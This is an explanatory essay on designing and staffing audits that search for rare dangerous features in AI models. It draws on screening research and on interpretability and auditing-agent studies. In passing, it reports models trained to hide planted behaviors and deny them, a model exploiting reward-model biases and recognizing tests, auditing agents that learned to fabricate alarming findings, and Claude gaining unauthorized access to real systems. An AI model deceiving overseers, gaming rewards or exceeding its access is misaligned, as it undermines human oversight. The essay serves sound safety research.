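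A lower criterion can be worth its drawbacks, but it can't help with a target that looks harmless to the reviewer. Li and colleagues distinguish misses that happen at random from those that would happen again if the same person searched the same image. When targets were clearly visible, nearly all the misses in their experiments seemed random, and they suspect only more time and attention would reduce these. When targets were faint, more of the misses were repeatable, and a simple intervention that drew attention to easily overlooked targets prevented some of them. A dashboard might do the same by highlighting the weaker examples that don't fit the label, so that the reviewer of "Exaggerated marketing claims" notices the false test reports further down.

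### Should organizers mislead reviewers about prevalence?

Some of the most effective remedies depend on a false belief. After a burst, people expect more targets than there are, and Kunar and colleagues gave people made-up error rates. This is harmless in a laboratory if someone explains it afterward, but an auditor's false belief could affect a safety decision. In the earlier saboteur example, an auditor who started at a probability of 1% ended at about 25%. With equally strong evidence, a reviewer who wrongly believes that a quarter of the features are dangerous would end at 91%.

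The deception would also be hard to keep up. Most flags turn out to be mistaken, and reviewers who hear about the results will soon work out that real dangers are rare. Kunar and colleagues didn't test whether people would keep believing feedback that was far from their actual performance. If reviewers caught an organizer inventing miss rates, the organizer would struggle to get them to trust the real ones.

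Planted targets can raise reviewers' expectations without deceiving them. If a tenth of the queue consists of planted dashboards and reviewers know this, they can rightly expect about one target in every ten items, even though real dangers are much rarer. Airport screeners know that some of the threats they see are fictional but still have to take each one seriously. Reviewers can also see their true miss rate on the planted items, which may be alarming enough without exaggeration. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known items, one with a realistic prevalence of targets to measure performance and another with more targets to provide feedback.

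Telling reviewers how common targets are is unlikely to replace this experience. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations from experience affect searches differently than expectations from instructions.

Asking reviewers for probabilities requires no deception. The reviewer gives an honest estimate, and the organization openly chooses to investigate everything above, say, 5%, because a miss would do so much harm. But this works only if the reviewer has read enough of the dashboard to become suspicious. Someone who stops after six advertisements will honestly enter a probability near zero, and lowering the cutoff later won't catch the false test reports at the bottom of the page.

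## How much do second readers and AI screening help?

An organization can have several people check each item, or add an AI system as another reader, instead of making one reviewer more reliable. How many more targets the readers find depends on how the organization combines their answers and on whether they miss the same targets.

### Two or three readers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous features, and a flag from either is enough to report a feature. A dangerous feature then goes unreported only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of dangerous features.

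The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a feature with a misleading label is hard for everyone. If each reviewer misses a share m, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two readers each miss 30% of the target features (m) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (r), both will miss the same target 19.5% of the time. The result would be the same if they always gave the same answer on half of the features and judged the other half independently.

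The organization could instead report a feature only if both readers flag it, or if at least two out of three do. The table shows how each rule performs on the invented review queue of 90 dangerous and 9,999 harmless features, when each reader misses 30% of the dangerous features and flags 10% of the harmless ones. In the correlated columns, the readers all give the same answer on half of the features.

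| Who has to flag a feature | Missed, independent | Missed, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader | 30% | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 9% | 19.5% | 1,900 | 1,450 |
| Both of two | 51% | 40.5% | 100 | 550 |
| Two of three | 22% | 26% | 280 | 640 |

Accepting a flag from either reader prevents the most misses but adds many false alarms. A single reader could also catch more targets by flagging more readily, which would raise more false alarms too. These readers have a d′ of about 1.8. One of them working alone, with a criterion low enough to produce 1,900 false alarms, would miss about 18% of the dangerous features. Two independent readers miss half as many for the same number of false alarms, so the second reader is clearly useful. If the readers' errors are correlated, the pair misses 19.5%, compared with about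 23% for a single reader who raises 1,450 false alarms, so the second reader doubles the reading time for a small gain.

Majority voting increases the share of targets missed when each reader misses more than half of them, as it did for the students who labeled rare blast cells. If three readers each missed 60% of the targets independently, a majority vote would miss 65%, while accepting a flag from any one reader would miss only 22%.

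### Double reading and arbitration

When the two radiologists in a double reading disagree, a screening program can send the case to arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides.

If the arbiter is an independent reader of the same skill, arbitration has the same result as a majority of three but takes much less work. In the invented queue, the first two readers would disagree about 1,838 features, so the arbiter would read only those instead of all 10,089. About 2% of the disputed features would be dangerous, more than twice the share in the whole queue. The arbiter would eliminate about 1,620 of the 1,900 false alarms, but would also overrule 11 correct flags. Whether removing those false alarms is worth losing the 11 correct flags depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm.

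The best recent figures on double reading come from the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared it with AI-supported screening. According to epocrates, double reading found 73.8% of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The trial had no group screened by a single reader without AI, so it can't show how much the second reader contributed.

Researchers can estimate how many cancers screening misses because undetected cancers usually grow. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) count "interval cancers", which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The count only approximates readers' mistakes, because some interval cancers were too small to see at screening and some missed cancers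 take longer than two years to appear. But it includes misses that nobody noticed at the time, and audits of AI models have no equivalent count.

### AI as a reader: the MASAI trial

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI-supported group, and the AI's risk score determined whether a second also read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

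ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes the earlier results, a 44% reduction in reading work and a 29% increase in cancers found. The final results add the interval cancer rates, which HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

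ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That claim is too strong, because the rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, and chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 13. The trial shows that AI support was not appreciably worse than a second radiologist at preventing interval cancers, but not that it was better. This result is still valuable because AI support saves so much work.

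The 29% increase in cancers found also needs careful interpretation. If double reading found 73.8% of cancers and left 1.76 per 1,000 women undetected, it found about 5.0 per 1,000, and a 29% increase brings that to 6.4. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm.

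These figures imply that screening with AI found about 80% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Most of that increase comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and little from a fall in interval cancers. Similarly, an audit that reports more dangerous features than the previous one doesn't show that fewer remain undetected.

### AI cues when targets are rare

AI support can also make readers less likely to flag a scan. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which radiologists read a set of mammograms that contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. With AI support, their sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell by 7% and their specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) rose by 28%. The average time for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

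The original screening assessments had much lower sensitivity and much higher specificity than the study's readers had without AI. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in the breast clinic, where radiologists reported more readily when cancers were common. The AI may have counteracted this readiness by indicating that many of the images readers would have flagged looked harmless. If so, the result can't be applied to real screening, where readers are already cautious about flagging images, and MASAI found no such loss.

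To see what a cue does when targets are rare, suppose an AI system marks 90% of the dangerous features in the invented queue and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Features | Dangerous | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 1,081 | 81 | 7.5% |
| Unmarked | 9,008 | 9 | 0.1% |

Targets are much more common among the features the AI marks than among those it leaves unmarked. Even so, about 12 of every 13 marks are mistaken, and a reader who finds this out may stop taking them seriously. Among unmarked features, targets are about nine times rarer than in the whole queue. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the reader will be less alert there and will miss a larger share of the targets that the AI has already missed.

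### When the AI is wrong

People also tend to accept an automated system's recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

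| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than one would hope for from a real product. A better system would mislead people less often, but people might trust it more and check it less.

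Automation bias has also appeared outside mammography. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Warning auditors that labels may be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The bias can also make a second reader less useful by correlating the two readers' errors. The figures above imply a correlation between the AI suggestions' errors and the radiologists' errors of 0.5 to 0.6 for the inexperienced group and nearly 0.4 for the most experienced. The assumed correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers was therefore not pessimistic, at least for a person who sees the AI's answer before giving their own. Two people who read the same automated label first may also make correlated errors, even if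 they never talk to each other.

### How accurate are automated labels?

Almost every dashboard gives auditors AI advice in the form of automated labels. Earlier tests of these labels had mixed results, and the pass rate depended heavily on which model wrote them. The newest results are for neurons, which some researchers now prefer to SAE features.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and wrote a description of each neuron. Another model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. A description that is too broad can pass this test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would separate its passages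 from random text nearly as well as "Colorado" would.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replaced the neuron's activity with what its description predicted. This undid 73% of the repairable damage, although the test covered only passages where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

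These results are encouraging for auditors who have to rely on labels, but the remaining errors may not be random. Most neurons had one main role, though some had others too. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare role involving tornadoes. A label can accurately describe nearly all of such a neuron's activity and still omit the rare role an auditor is looking for.

Older descriptions often omit a neuron's effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron's automated description covers when it activates but doesn't mention John. An auditor with only that description would have little chance of recognizing what the two cases have in common.

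In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons help with safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one given additional training) with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been given backdoors or had become misaligned through fine-tuning. The comparison needs no SAE, so it avoids the gaps in an SAE's dictionary, but it does need an original model without the problem.

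### Sentences instead of labels

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn activations into short texts, which give an auditor more to read than a label does but also more claims that could be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the texts for Claude Opus 4.6 against the passages the model had been given. A substantial share of the claims were false, and more training did not reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA's text named a specific chronicle that was not in the passage.

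Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage. Claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, which supports the researchers' habit of looking for recurring themes. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much less accurately the activation could be rebuilt from the remaining text. Deleting true claims reduced accuracy more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

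These checks all test claims about what the model was reading, which anyone can look up. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader", and nobody knows whether those are true as often. Independent evidence can help test them. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages, and the NLA's texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real native language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

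NLAs can also miss rare targets because they take so much compute to run. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, this method detected recognition less often than the model stated it in writing. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, but even tokens right next to the written remarks often produced texts that did not mention a test.

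The chance of catching a short passage this way is easy to calculate. If k of a response's n tokens reveal the target, a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − k/n)⁵⁰

If 20 tokens in a response of 4,000 reveal that the model recognizes a test, 50 texts, each describing one randomly chosen token, have a 22% chance of covering at least one of those 20. A reader who read all 50 texts without a mistake would still miss the target more than three times out of four.

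### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can use these tools and report its conclusions to a person. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with planted behaviors, to measure how well such agents do. The 14 behaviors include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four models for each behavior by combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess it. Their agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

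| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue text written by another AI | 58.0% |

SAEs made little difference, and adding a tool could do harm. The researchers found that agents sometimes hardly used a tool, could not tell its useful output from noise, or saw relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. A human auditor given a new kind of dashboard could fail in the same ways, so a tool's accuracy in isolation is a poor guide to what it adds to an audit.

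The average also hides large differences between models. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Models that had learned from examples of the behavior were much harder to expose, and better training against confessions eliminated most of the tool's advantage on them. A dangerous tendency that developed by accident would probably not come with documents describing it, so the lower success rates may be more realistic.

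One result shows that readers who work differently can catch each other's misses. The agent with ordinary chat recognized the planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With the conversation summaries, it found animal welfare in 37 and deference in 41. If an organization ran both versions and accepted a correct guess from either, and if their misses were independent, it would find animal welfare about 97% of the time and deference about 74%. A second run with the same tools would be less likely to catch what the first missed.

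NLAs also improved an agent's performance on a different test, which used the model with a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. Even without access to the training data, agents with NLAs could discover that the model was knowingly exploiting biases in its reward model. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them. However, agents with NLAs did not find significantly more of the habits.

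AuditBench includes no harmless models, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first trained auditing agents by rewarding alarming findings or correct guesses about planted behaviors. The agents learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. The researchers then rewarded the better of two investigations and made half of the training targets harmless. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and trained this way scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

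An agent trained on targets that are half harmful may still expect too many or too few dangers when it audits real models. Experiments on people suggest that expectations from training can carry over, but they don't show whether this also happens with AI agents.

### What is left for the human

AI auditors can make an otherwise impossible review feasible, but they add another source of error for the person who receives their conclusions. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyze the evidence and still had doubts about whether its AI tools were describing it correctly.

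An auditor of model internals can be in a similar position at every stage. One AI system writes a feature's label, another decides whether the feature belongs in the queue, and a third groups and ranks what remains, as Claude did with the transcripts from Mythos Preview. The human then judges whether an AI-written account of a suspicious case is right, instead of searching for dangers among mostly harmless dashboards. This takes less time and the targets are less rare, but the human depends on what the account includes.

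In this arrangement, a dangerous feature has to pass every automated stage and then be flagged by the human, so each stage can only add misses. In the original worked example, the filter keeps 90% of dangerous features and the reader catches 80% of those, so together they find 72%. Two more stages that each keep 90% would reduce that to 58%. If the AI and the human instead both examined every feature, and a flag from either was enough, they would miss only 2% if their errors were independent. But the human would have to read a million dashboards, which at one minute each would take about eight years of full-time work.

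MASAI avoided this choice by using the AI to decide how many people would read each image, with a minimum of one. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for using AI to direct human attention than for letting AI discard items unread. An audit can't copy this arrangement exactly, because it has far too many features for a person to look at each one. It has to discard most of them unread, and the reader's hit rate won't reflect any dangerous ones it discards, because that rate covers only the features in the queue.

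The only direct way to find the filter's misses is to look at features it rejected, but a small random sample can detect only a very bad filter. In the worked example, the filter rejects 989,911 features, of which 10 are dangerous. If someone reads a random 3,000 of them and correctly finds none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the rejected features are dangerous. That limit is about 990 features, but the whole dictionary has only 100 dangerous ones. The sample would need about 256,000 features to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 10.

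Sampling mostly from features that the filter narrowly rejected would find its mistakes more efficiently if they were borderline cases. It would do little to catch a dangerous feature with a misleading label, because the filter may have rejected that feature with complete confidence.

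## How should an audit for rare dangerous features be designed and staffed?

Nobody seems to have published a tested design for this kind of audit. The design here uses the queue from the filtering example, in which software reduced a million features to 10,089, of which 90 are dangerous. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried the choice in an audit of an AI model, "borrowed" means that the evidence comes from people searching for other things, and "guesswork" means that there is only an argument for it.

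| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A written list of dangers, with room for others | Borrowed from lung scans |
| A reporting threshold based on the cost of a miss | Borrowed from signal detection theory, but the cost is guesswork |
| Separate passes for separate dangers | Borrowed from baggage X-rays |
| Graded answers instead of yes or no | Borrowed from the labeling of blood cells |
| Planted targets | Tested with whole models, borrowed from airports for single items |
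| A second reader who can't see the first one's answers | Borrowed from mammography |
| A sample of rejected features | Guesswork |
| A rule for what happens to a flag | Guesswork |

### What should a reader report?

This audit looks for six dangers: deceiving users, hiding information from the developer, sabotaging work, cheating on tests, evading security controls and manipulating people. Each entry describes a behavior rather than a topic, because a feature related to fraud may only help the model recognize fraud. Each entry also has two example dashboards, one that belongs in the category and one that only looks as if it does. Auditors use a seventh entry to report anything else that seems dangerous, because people can miss what they weren't told to look for. Most radiologists who had been told to look for lung nodules overlooked a large breast tumor.

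A dashboard rarely shows how a feature affects the model's behavior. Readers therefore estimate how likely the feature is to prove dangerous if somebody tests it. They choose from six grades: below 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 300, 1 in 100, 1 in 30, 1 in 10, and 1 in 3 or more. Most of the grades are at the low end because nearly all the answers should fall there. Readers will probably misjudge such small probabilities, but their ranking of the features can still be useful.

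The organizers decide which grades lead to a test. If a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm, a feature with probability p of being dangerous is worth testing when

p × M > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + M)

The reader in the filtering example finds 80% of the dangerous features in the queue and flags 10% of the harmless ones. These rates match an M of about 70, or a threshold of 1.4%. If checking a flag takes half an hour, this reader is treating one missed dangerous feature as equal to 35 hours spent checking harmless ones.

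Most people would say a missed tendency to sabotage is much worse than that. But with an M of 1,000, the same reader would find 98% of the dangerous features and also flag about 4,900 harmless ones. Checking those would take 2,450 hours, almost five times as long as reading the queue. The number of flags a laboratory can check will often determine the threshold. The laboratory should publish the M that its threshold implies, so that outsiders can judge whether it is spending enough.

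### From the queue to a confirmed danger

Two people read each dashboard without seeing each other's answers. Six separate passes, one for each danger, would triple the reading time, so each reader concentrates on three of the six dangers and reports any others they happen to notice. Suppose a reader finds 80% of the dangers on their own half of the list and 40% of the rest. If the two readers' misses are independent, the pair finds 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%. Two readers who each searched for all six dangers and found 80% would also reach 88% together if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Dividing the list may therefore find as many dangers as having both readers search for all six, though nobody has measured how many dangers readers find outside their own half.

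The organizers add 60 dashboards of known dangerous features before the filter runs, so that they can measure the filter's misses as well as the readers'. Readers know that the queue contains planted features but not how many, and they get no feedback on them until the audit ends. About 54 of the 60 should pass the filter, which raises the share of dangerous features in the queue from 0.9% to 1.4%. Readers may therefore catch a slightly larger share of dangerous features than they would without the planted ones.

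Readers practice each morning on a second set of known features. They judge ten dashboards, five of them dangerous, and learn the answers immediately. This copies the bursts of frequent targets that reduced misses in simulated baggage screening. A five-week audit would need 125 dangerous dashboards for practice alone, unless some were reused.

The organizers also mix in 1,000 unmarked features that the filter rejected. Half are a random sample and half are the ones that came closest to passing. The random sample is too small to reveal anything but large failures of the filter. The planted features test the filter with much less reading.

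If either reader's grade is above the threshold, an investigator spends half an hour on the feature, reading its weaker examples and steering the model with it. The investigator may close the case because of a test result but never because the label sounds harmless. If the feature appears to cause harmful behavior, someone with the authority to delay the model's release hears about it within a day, while the readers continue through the queue. Investigators don't tell readers about every false alarm, because hearing about them constantly would probably make readers more reluctant to report.

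### Where do planted features come from?

The best source of planted features is a model that researchers trained to have a known hidden behavior, such as the 56 models in AuditBench. The researchers compare its features with those of the original model, then amplify and suppress the ones that differ. They keep any feature that turns the hidden behavior on or off. They make dashboards for these features with the same text collection and labeling software as the real dashboards, so that readers can't recognize the planted ones by their format.

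These plants may be too easy to find. A behavior that a model was trained to show can leave stronger traces than one that developed by accident. The AuditBench models that learned their behavior from documents were especially easy to expose. Selection makes the problem worse, because a feature can become a plant only after somebody has found and understood it. Readers may also recognize the behaviors of published models they have read about.

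Organizers can make some plants harder by choosing features with dull labels, or features whose danger appears only in the weaker examples. The overall hit rate then depends on the mix of easy and hard plants. Suppose readers find 90% of easy plants and 50% of hard ones. With 45 easy and 15 hard plants, they find 80% overall, but with 15 easy and 45 hard, they find 60%. Nobody knows which mix resembles the dangers in a real model, so the audit should report the two rates separately and treat the rate for hard plants as the safer guide.

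### Choosing and training readers

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. In an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker describe the experiment in more detail in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), where they then try to predict who will do well.

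In one study, 141 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. They found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. A student's accuracy with common targets was the best predictor of their accuracy with rare ones, with a correlation of 0.67, and alone accounted for about 45% of the variation between students. Adding measures of visual memory, vigilance, control of attention and introversion raised this to 52%. All the tests together took an hour.

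Peltier and Becker concluded that the additional traits matter specifically for rare targets, because those traits did not predict accuracy with common targets. But their calculation controlled for each student's accuracy with rare targets, which would hide much of the traits' influence. On their own, visual memory and vigilance correlated weakly with accuracy on common targets. The tests may therefore identify people who search well in general, or students who were trying hard that day.

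Age is little help in choosing readers. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, asked 380 adults aged 20 to 80 to look for guns among everyday objects. Participants found 95% of 16 guns when half of the displays contained a gun, and 86% of the same guns when 4% did. Older people lost slightly less accuracy, apparently because they searched longer before giving up, but age explained less than 2% of the variation.

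The most useful of these results for an audit is that a short test with common targets can replace a long one with rare targets. Applicants could judge 60 dashboards, half of them dangerous, in three hours. A test with 30 dangerous features at the queue's prevalence of 0.9% would need more than 3,300 dashboards and take 167 hours. Finding a T requires no judgment about what a model might do with it, so it is unknown whether the short test also works for text.

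Training should therefore concentrate on that judgment. Trainees could read a dashboard, predict what will happen when someone amplifies the feature, and then see the result. Pairs of features on the same subject, one that causes harm and one that helps the model refuse, would be especially instructive. This training design is guesswork, but it would give trainees feedback they will seldom get during the audit.

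### How many people, for how long?

At three minutes each, 10,000 dashboards take one reader 500 hours. In this audit, readers work for 30 minutes at a time, take a 10-minute break, and stop after eight sessions a day. The session length is close to what airport screeners preferred in a survey. The four-hour daily limit is a guess, prompted by the radiologists who became less accurate after a day's work.

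A reader then completes 80 dashboards a day and needs 125 working days, or 25 weeks, to finish the queue. Five readers can finish in five weeks. Finishing in two weeks takes 13 readers, or 25 if two people read every dashboard. The planted and rejected features add about 53 hours to each complete reading of the queue.

It may be better to shorten the queue and have two people read each feature. Suppose the filter gives each feature a score, and the scores follow one bell curve for dangerous features and another for harmless ones. If the filter keeps 90% of the dangerous features and 1% of the harmless ones, a stricter cutoff would keep 85% and 0.5%, which halves the queue. The table assumes that one reader finds 80% of the dangerous features in the queue and two find 88%, that the two readers' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, and that each flag takes half an hour to check.

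| Plan | Hours of reading | Dangerous features found, of 100 | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole queue, one reader | 500 | 72 | 1,000 | 540 |
| Whole queue, two readers | 1,000 | 79 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Half the queue, two readers | 500 | 75 | 725 | 400 |

Reading half the queue twice finds slightly more than reading all of it once, and takes less work overall. Reading the whole queue twice finds another four or five dangerous features but takes 860 more hours. With five readers and three investigators, reading half the queue twice would take about five weeks.

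The advantage disappears if the filter's scores are bad at ranking the features that pass it. If the discarded half contained as many dangerous features as the remaining half, two readers would find only 40 of the 100. The planted features can help test this. If many of them pass the filter with low scores, the organizers should keep the whole queue.

Readers could instead spend six minutes on each dashboard in the smaller queue. This would find as many dangerous features as having two readers check the whole queue if each reader's miss rate fell from 20% to 12%. In Peltier and Becker's experiment, students who took longer to decide that a target was absent tended to be more accurate with rare targets (a correlation of 0.79). But making people wait before answering didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect in earlier experiments, so extra minutes may help only readers who use them to search.

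All of these plans require much more human reading than some current monitoring does. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, automated filtering leaves about 50 agent transcripts a week for people to review. At that rate, 10,000 items would take almost four years. A transcript can take far longer to read than a dashboard, but a laboratory would probably still have to hire people for this audit or make its filter much stricter.

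### How many planted features are enough?

If readers find all n planted features, the organizers can be 95% confident that the miss rate for features of that kind is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 plants, this is 4.9%. It takes about 300 plants without a single miss to get the limit down to 1%.

If readers miss some, let m be the share they miss. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, is

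[m + z²/2n ± z √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 misses in 60, m is 20% and the interval runs from 12% to 32%. Estimating a miss rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points would require about 250 plants.

Sixty plants are too few to show which readers are best. If 54 pass the filter and two of the five readers see each one, every reader sees about 22. A reader whose true miss rate is 20% would miss one or none about 5% of the time, and eight or more about 6% of the time. The organizers would need about 290 plants per reader to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a reader who misses 20% from one who misses 30%. Goodhew and Edwards had the same difficulty with their 16 rare guns. The reliability of people's scores was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error.

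### What does finding nothing show?

Suppose that investigators check every flag and confirm no dangerous features. In the filtering example, the filter and one reader together catch 72% of dangerous features, so they miss each one with a probability of 28%. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all of k dangerous features is 0.28ᵏ:

| Dangerous features in the dictionary | Chance of finding none |
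|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against three or more dangerous features but weak evidence against one. Someone who thought before the audit that there was a 10% chance of exactly one dangerous feature and a 90% chance of none should still think afterward that there is a 3% chance of one.

The 72% catch rate is an estimate. If the audit missed 17 of the 60 planted features, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 19% to 41%, and the chance of missing all three dangerous features could be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. Investigators can also wrongly dismiss dangerous features that readers flag. If they confirm only 90% of them, the whole process catches 65% of dangerous features, and the chance of missing all three rises from 2% to 4%. Planted features should therefore go through the investigation too.

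Independence matters more than either of these. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the audit can't detect the kind of danger the model has, and that it otherwise catches 90% of dangerous features. The average detection rate is still 72%, but the chance of missing all three features is now 20% instead of 2%. Plants can't reveal this problem if the organizers overlook the same kind of danger.

Features that an audit doesn't cover can't affect its hit rate. A search for a different kind of target illustrates this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents. It had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic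 came across the set while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR.

The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The known incidents can be used like planted targets to estimate the scan's miss rate, but four is a very small sample. By the formula above, finding all four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they provide little evidence of how well the scan would find a different kind of incident.

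### Who should run the audit?

A developer that chooses the planted features, investigates the flags and writes the report can make its own audit look good without meaning to. It is safer for an outside organization to choose the plants, keep the answer key and check a sample of the flags that investigators closed. The developer's staff can still do much of the reading, since they know the model best.

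Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees' access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

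In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is the more serious problem for an audit of features, because an outsider who confirms a danger but can't delay the release depends on the developer to act. Social ties bias a count of missed planted features less than they bias an overall judgment, provided that the outsider fixed the list of planted features in advance.

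A more basic objection, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims an auditor could verify. A miss rate on planted features would be such a claim, but people could still dispute it because nobody has agreed on what makes a set of planted features representative.

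### METR's review of a null result

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could, without anyone knowing, be severely and pervasively misaligned, meaning that they have harmful aims in most situations. It claims that the results of the company's alignment assessment make this unlikely, so its safety argument depends partly on not having found evidence of such misalignment.

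In October, METR published a review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

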